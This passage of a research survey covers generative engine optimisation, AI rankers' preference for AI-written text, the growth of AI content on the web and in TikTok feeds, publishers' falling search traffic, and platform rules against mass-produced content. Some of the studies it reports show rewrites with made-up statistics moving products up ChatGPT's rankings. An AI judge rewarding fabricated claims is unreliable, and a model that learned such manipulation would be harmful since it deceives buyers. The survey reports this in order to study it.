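The results also varied a lot between runs. With equal prices and the addresses in a shuffled order, CORE won for 82.5% of brands on Gemini. With two fixed orders, one the reverse of the other, it won for only 24% and 29%. If order were the only cause, the shuffled result would probably fall between the other two, as it did on ChatGPT. Something else may have changed between the runs. A producer who pays for this kind of optimisation could suddenly lose its benefits in the same way.

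All five methods rewrote both the product descriptions and the customer reviews. Rewriting reviews is harmless when the brands are invented, but a real seller who did it would deceive buyers even if every number was correct.

Commercial GEO also involves more than editing one page. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared academic tests with what GEO companies say about their own work. The companies write many posts to match the different ways people might ask a question, place them on sites such as Reddit as well as the client's own, and keep checking whether AI answers mention the client. This adds promotional content to the web, often without telling readers that it is advertising. Experiments that edit a fixed set of pages can't measure that increase. Company websites show what these firms sell, but they are poor evidence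 of how well it works.

### Do AI evaluators prefer AI text?

Some rankers and AI judges may reward text simply because it reads like the work of a language model. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai et al., 2024) found that neural search models tended to rank documents rewritten by language models above human originals with much the same meaning. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito et al., 2025) found that language models tended to choose products, academic papers and films with AI-written descriptions over those with human-written ones.

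El and Zou cite work by Panickssery and colleagues showing that language models can recognise their own text and favour it. If this preference is widespread, producers have a reason to run their writing through a language model even when doing so doesn't help readers. The preference would also distort experiments that use one language model to judge another.

The GEO experiments provide evidence that AI judges can reward style over substance. One method in the live test added statistics to product descriptions, and its instructions allowed it to make them up. An automated check found unsupported numbers in all 80 of its descriptions, and human reviewers agreed in all ten they checked. ChatGPT ranked these pages about third out of six on average and the originals about fifth, although the products had the same specifications. The numbers might have impressed human shoppers too, but the study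 didn't test this.

The effect of a rewrite also depends on the type of evaluator. In *GEO-BENCH*, adding quotations, statistics or citations moved items up in the rankings of all four language models. Nimase and colleagues also tried a ranker that scores each item's match with the query separately, without comparing items. With that ranker, items with added citations stayed almost where they were, while those with added quotations or statistics moved down.

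There is also evidence against a general preference for AI text. Kong and colleagues gave the same descriptions and reviews to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, this time as plain text instead of live pages. The originals were made from fill-in templates, without a language model. Claude ranked them first for 45% of brands and ranked CORE's versions last on average. But it ranked the rewrites from one of the other methods first for 41% of brands, so it seems to have penalised certain kinds of rewriting and not AI text in general.

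In *GEO-BENCH*, a language model also rewrote descriptions only to make them more fluent, simpler or more technical, and these versions gained 0.02 at most. If AI authorship alone brought a large advantage, the rewrites should have gained more. This is only an indirect test, because Nimase and colleagues didn't set out to compare human and AI authors, and some of the original descriptions were for fictitious products.

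The effect of style may also depend on the task. Nimase and colleagues mention a study by Wan and colleagues in which stylistic features such as scientific references had little influence on how language models weighed evidence on disputed questions. In product rankings, the same kind of feature was enough to move an item up the list.

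## What appears in search results and feeds since generative AI

Search results contained many heavily optimised pages before AI made such pages easy to write. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tracked the top 20 results for 7,392 product-review queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They ran the searches once in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. ChatGPT came out during the study, which ended before Google put AI Overviews above its results.

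The researchers counted pages with affiliate links, which earn commission.

| Where the pages came from | Pages with affiliate links |
|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% |
| Bing | 42% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% |
| ChatNoir, a research search engine | 18% |
| ClueWeb22, a large collection of web pages | 2% |

ChatNoir searches part of ClueWeb22 and ranks pages by a simple word-matching formula. Its results are a fairer comparison than the whole collection, since most pages in the collection aren't product reviews. But ChatNoir also returned fewer reviews than the commercial search engines, which probably explains some of the gap.

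Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links, with a correlation of −0.99 between position in the results and the average number of links at that position. In Google's results, the average fell by about 0.2 links per place, so pages in first place had nearly four more than pages in twentieth. The correlation is so strong because each average covers thousands of pages, but individual pages vary too much for their links to predict their rank. Higher-ranked pages were also longer and more repetitive on average, which suggests optimisation, though the researchers didn't ask readers whether the reviews were useful.

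Google made 11 substantial updates to its ranker during the study. Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of an update, and most of those the researchers identified were defunct by the end of the study. Between updates, however, affiliate pages slowly regained their positions. Bevendorff and colleagues describe the updates' effects as mostly short-lived but don't say how long they lasted. They also can't tell how much of the recovery came from publishers changing their pages and how much from new sites replacing old ones.

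Google's results improved somewhat over the year. From late August 2023, the difference in the number of affiliate links between the first and twentieth results shrank to little more than one. The most common newcomers among the top sites were magazines, which suggests that established titles were adding low-quality review sections to profit from their reputation.

A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that product reviews don't reflect the overall quality of its search results. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) studied other queries, starting in October 2023. By March 2024, an average of only 36% of the links for each query remained. Even so, three core updates and two spam updates during the study seem to have had little effect on the average quality of the sites Google returned.

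### AI-written sites in Bing's results

In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for sites that consist mostly of AI-written text. Between February and August 2025, they searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles. They judged each site on 15 of its pages, because a detector that is often wrong about one page can be reliable across many. In tests, their method wrongly flagged about 0.1% of human-written sites.

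Of the 18,169 sites that could be classified, 13.6% were mostly AI text, and 44% of the Bing searches had at least one such site in the top ten. The AI sites' median rank was 12, compared with 11 for the others. Bing showed no sign of the preference for AI text that researchers have found in some neural search models. It didn't seem to penalise AI text much either, although the comparison leaves out any site that Bing had pushed below the top 20.

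About two-thirds of the AI sites existed before 2023. Some were on abandoned domains that someone had revived. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on topics ranging from the weather to tattoos.

Other sites had been active all along and switched to AI. He and Govindan compared how many new pages the Internet Archive captured from each site before and after ChatGPT's release. The number rose to 2.3 times its earlier level at the median AI site and fell to 0.7 times at the median non-AI site. This is the best evidence in these surveys that existing producers changed their output. It may exaggerate the change, because the researchers started with sites that appeared in search results in 2025, and a site that publishes more pages has more chances to appear.

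### How much of the web is AI-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of crawlable web pages by August 2026. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrects for errors made by AI-text detectors. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and found clear signs of AI in 10% of English-language pages. Graphite, a search optimisation firm, has a much higher estimate for new articles, according to Search Engine Journal.

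| Estimate | What it covers | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| He and Govindan | Sites first archived in early 2025 | 25% |
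| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

Some of these differences arise because old pages stay online, which keeps AI's share of all pages lower than its share of new ones. Suppose a site has 100 pages, 10 of them AI-written, and adds 50 more, half of them AI-written. AI's share rises from 10% to 23%, and it will keep rising as long as half of each new batch is AI-written. According to Visokay and colleagues, Graphite's figure has been roughly steady since early 2025, so AI text could keep accumulating even if publishers don't use AI more often than they do now.

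The gap between 33% and 10% for English pages is more surprising because both groups used the same detector. Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages it flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, adjusted for AI text that both detectors might have missed, and excluded pages with little text. These choices probably explain much of the gap, but the true figure remains uncertain. According to Pew Research Center, only 10% to 15% of pages give a publication date in their code, which also limits the estimate for pages published since ChatGPT's release.

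AI-generated sites are also getting harder to detect. He and Govindan's method identified nearly all the sites they made with Wix's AI website builder in 2025, but none of the 67 they made after Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026.

Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites and 11.6% of pages from the most-linked ones. The two least-linked groups of sites account for 79% of the growth in AI text since late 2021, though they also contain 71% of all pages. Sites in these groups, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant, probably get few visitors, so AI text could make up a much smaller share of what people read than of all pages.

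### One new account on TikTok

Measurements of AI content in feeds are less rigorous. For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new TikTok account and classified 294 of the first 500 videos in its feed (59%) as "AI slop". The data are from May 2026.

Kapwing describes slop as careless, low-quality content made to collect views or influence opinion, but it counted any video with obviously AI-generated visuals, as well as low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voiceovers. This rule would include a carefully made AI animation and might miss a poor video with convincing AI visuals.

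The 59% figure also comes from a single account. TikTok adjusts its feed to how people scroll, so if the tester paused on AI videos to classify them, TikTok may have shown more of them. One of the report's own headings gives a different figure, one in three.

Kapwing separately checked 10,742 videos from the pages TikTok provides for popular tags. The share it called slop ranged from 57% for children's videos to 1.3% for fashion. This sample is larger, but TikTok's ranking may also have affected which videos appeared on those pages. Neither sample shows what share of all TikTok videos is AI-made. Web archives, by contrast, show what is available but not how many people see it.

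### Fewer visits from Google

The clearest change for publishers since AI answers arrived is a loss of visitors. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the analytics company Chartbeat found a 40% fall in Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steep as the previous year's.

*Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that search also fell from 21% to 12% of North American publishers' page views between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Search's share could have fallen just because other traffic grew, as *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026) points out, but Rijo adds that overall traffic held steady. If so, page views from search fell by about 43%, which is close to Chartbeat's other figure.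 Over roughly the same period, more readers came directly or through privately shared links, according to *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026).

Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search* reported that search brought 19% of traffic to 565 American and British publishers in July 2025, about the same as in 2019. But that figure counts Google Discover, a personalised feed of articles, as search, so growth in Discover could have hidden a fall in ordinary search.

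AI answers probably caused much of the recent decline, since the field experiment by Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews reduced clicks to ordinary results by about 40%. That figure matches Chartbeat's partly by chance, because AI Overviews don't appear on every search, and Chartbeat's figures also include the effects of ranking changes and demand for news. Flynn and Fischer (2026) report in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* that visits to top American news sites peaked in November 2024, the month of the presidential election. Comparisons that start then partly reflect the end of election coverage.

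Search Engine Journal reports that large publishers lost 22% of their search traffic and medium-sized ones 47%, while small publishers' losses were nearly three times those of large ones. Chatbots have not made up for the lost traffic, bringing less than 1% of publishers' page views in 2025, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026).

### What newsrooms have changed

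There is much less evidence that publishers have changed their content in response. Abu-Fadel summarises interviews from the Reuters Institute's *Life after SEO*, in which newsrooms mostly describe measuring AI answers. Axios tests questions users might ask and tracks how often the answers cite its journalism. One of its executives says that its short, structured "Smart Brevity" style suits language models, but Axios adopted that style years before AI search. Jessie Willms of the Guardian regards generative engine optimisation as an addition to ordinary search optimisation, and not the first priority for a newsroom that hasn't done the basics. Digital Content Next found a similar attitude at Hearst Newspapers, Consumer Reports and Forbes.

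The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* describes a survey of 280 media leaders, who said they would respond to lost search traffic with more original reporting and video. PPC Land reports that they also plan to put less effort into traditional search optimisation. These are only intentions, and more original reporting is easy to promise. Researchers could check whether publishers follow through by comparing what they produced before and after, as Garz and Szucs did with German newspapers on Facebook.

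Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Fewer staff probably means less reporting, but staff numbers don't show which stories went unwritten. Much of that three-year period came before AI Overviews, so other changes in search may have contributed to the drop in traffic.

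Many publishers have also withheld content from AI companies. Abu-Fadel cites a finding that 48% of major news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by late 2023. Blocking leaves AI platforms with less content even if publishers don't change their articles. It can also reduce how often AI answers cite a publisher, because they are less likely to cite a page the platform can't retrieve. Ezra Eeman of the publishers' association WAN-IFRA suggests that publishers protect their premium journalism and leave freely available articles open to AI.

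### Rules against mass-produced content

Platforms have introduced rules against mass-produced content, most of which apply whether a person or an AI made it. In March 2024, Google banned publishing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate search rankings. It also banned buying expired web addresses to help low-quality content rank, a rule that may apply to some of the revived sites in He and Govindan's study.

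YouTube has focused mainly on which videos can earn money. In July 2025, it clarified that creators can't earn advertising money from mass-produced or repetitive videos. It has also removed channels, including two large ones in December 2025 that used AI to make fake film trailers. YouTube had stopped paying both channels earlier that year, then resumed after they began labelling their videos as fan-made or concept trailers. The labels later disappeared.

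YouTube's coming 10-million-view threshold for Shorts revenue will be harder to evade with a label, but it doesn't distinguish between AI and human work. A company that mass-produces popular AI videos could still qualify, while a person with a small audience would lose their payments. Viewer surveys, which some platforms now use in ranking, could better identify videos that people watch but don't value. They would also penalise bad videos made by people, which may be what viewers want.

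TikTok labels AI videos and lets users ask to see fewer of them. By November 2025, it had labelled 1.3 billion, according to Kapwing. But this setting works only on videos that TikTok recognises as AI-made. An October 2025 audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that platforms often failed to label AI content.

Stricter enforcement would catch more people who didn't use AI. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of sites are mostly AI text and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others. Even if the detector caught every AI site, about one in six of the sites it flagged would not be mostly AI text. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI.

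Ranking changes can also harm people who do careful work. HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, complained in 2024 that it had lost most of its Google traffic while large publishers with less thorough recommendations ranked above it. HouseFresh isn't a neutral judge of its rivals after losing traffic, but its account fits Bevendorff and colleagues' finding that magazines were moving into product reviews.

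None of the surveys shows that the supply of AI content fell after these rules. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI's share of web pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. He and Govindan found a dip in the share of AI sites among those first archived in the second half of 2025, but they suspect their detector missed text from newer AI models. The rules may still have had some effect, since AI content might have grown even faster without them.

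### Cheaper production or a reward from the ranker?

Production became much cheaper as AI content grew, so the growth doesn't show that ranking caused it. Suppose an article attracts 1,000 visits from search, each worth 1 cent to its publisher. If a person would charge $50 to write it, no publisher will commission it, because it earns only $10. If AI can write it for 10 cents, the publisher makes $9.90. The article now gets published, even though the algorithm would have ranked it the same way before.

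The same arithmetic helps explain why demotion may do little to reduce supply. If the platform cuts the article's visits by 90%, the publisher still earns $1, of which 90 cents is profit. The publisher would lose money only if the article got fewer than ten visits. Compensation rules like Chaimanowong's instead pay more for scarce content.

One way to look for the effect of incentives is to compare producers who have the same cheap AI tools but different reasons to seek search traffic. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 29.5% of .com pages, compared with about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Most of the gap remained after they adjusted for language, length and how well linked the sites were. Commercial sites have more to gain from search traffic, which could explain the difference. But universities and governments may also have stricter approval procedures and more concern for their reputation,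 and a small business such as a plumber's may use AI just to have a website at all.

In a sample of sites from Common Crawl, He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive at 80% of AI sites, compared with 60% of other sites. In Bing's results, the two shares were about the same. The AI sites were also less likely to offer subscriptions or ask for donations, so they seem to depend more on one-off visits than on returning readers.

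The motive is clearer in some cases. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared an advertising account and had together published more than 290,000 posts, with each site devoted to a narrow subject such as eggs. Another 32 nearly identical sites had no advertisements or affiliate links, but all linked to sites in a Russian network whose members pay for links to raise their search rankings. Those 32 sites seem to exist mainly to influence rankings, but a few dozen sites are too few to estimate how much of the AI text on the web has the same purpose.

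To separate the effect of ranking algorithms on content from the effect of AI, researchers would need a ranking rule that changed for some producers while AI costs changed equally for all. Google's updates might provide one. Bing would be a poor control because publishers usually make one version of a page for every search engine, so a page rewritten for Google changes Bing's results too. Comparing topics that an update strongly affected with topics it didn't affect would be more informative, as long as AI had become equally useful for writing about both.
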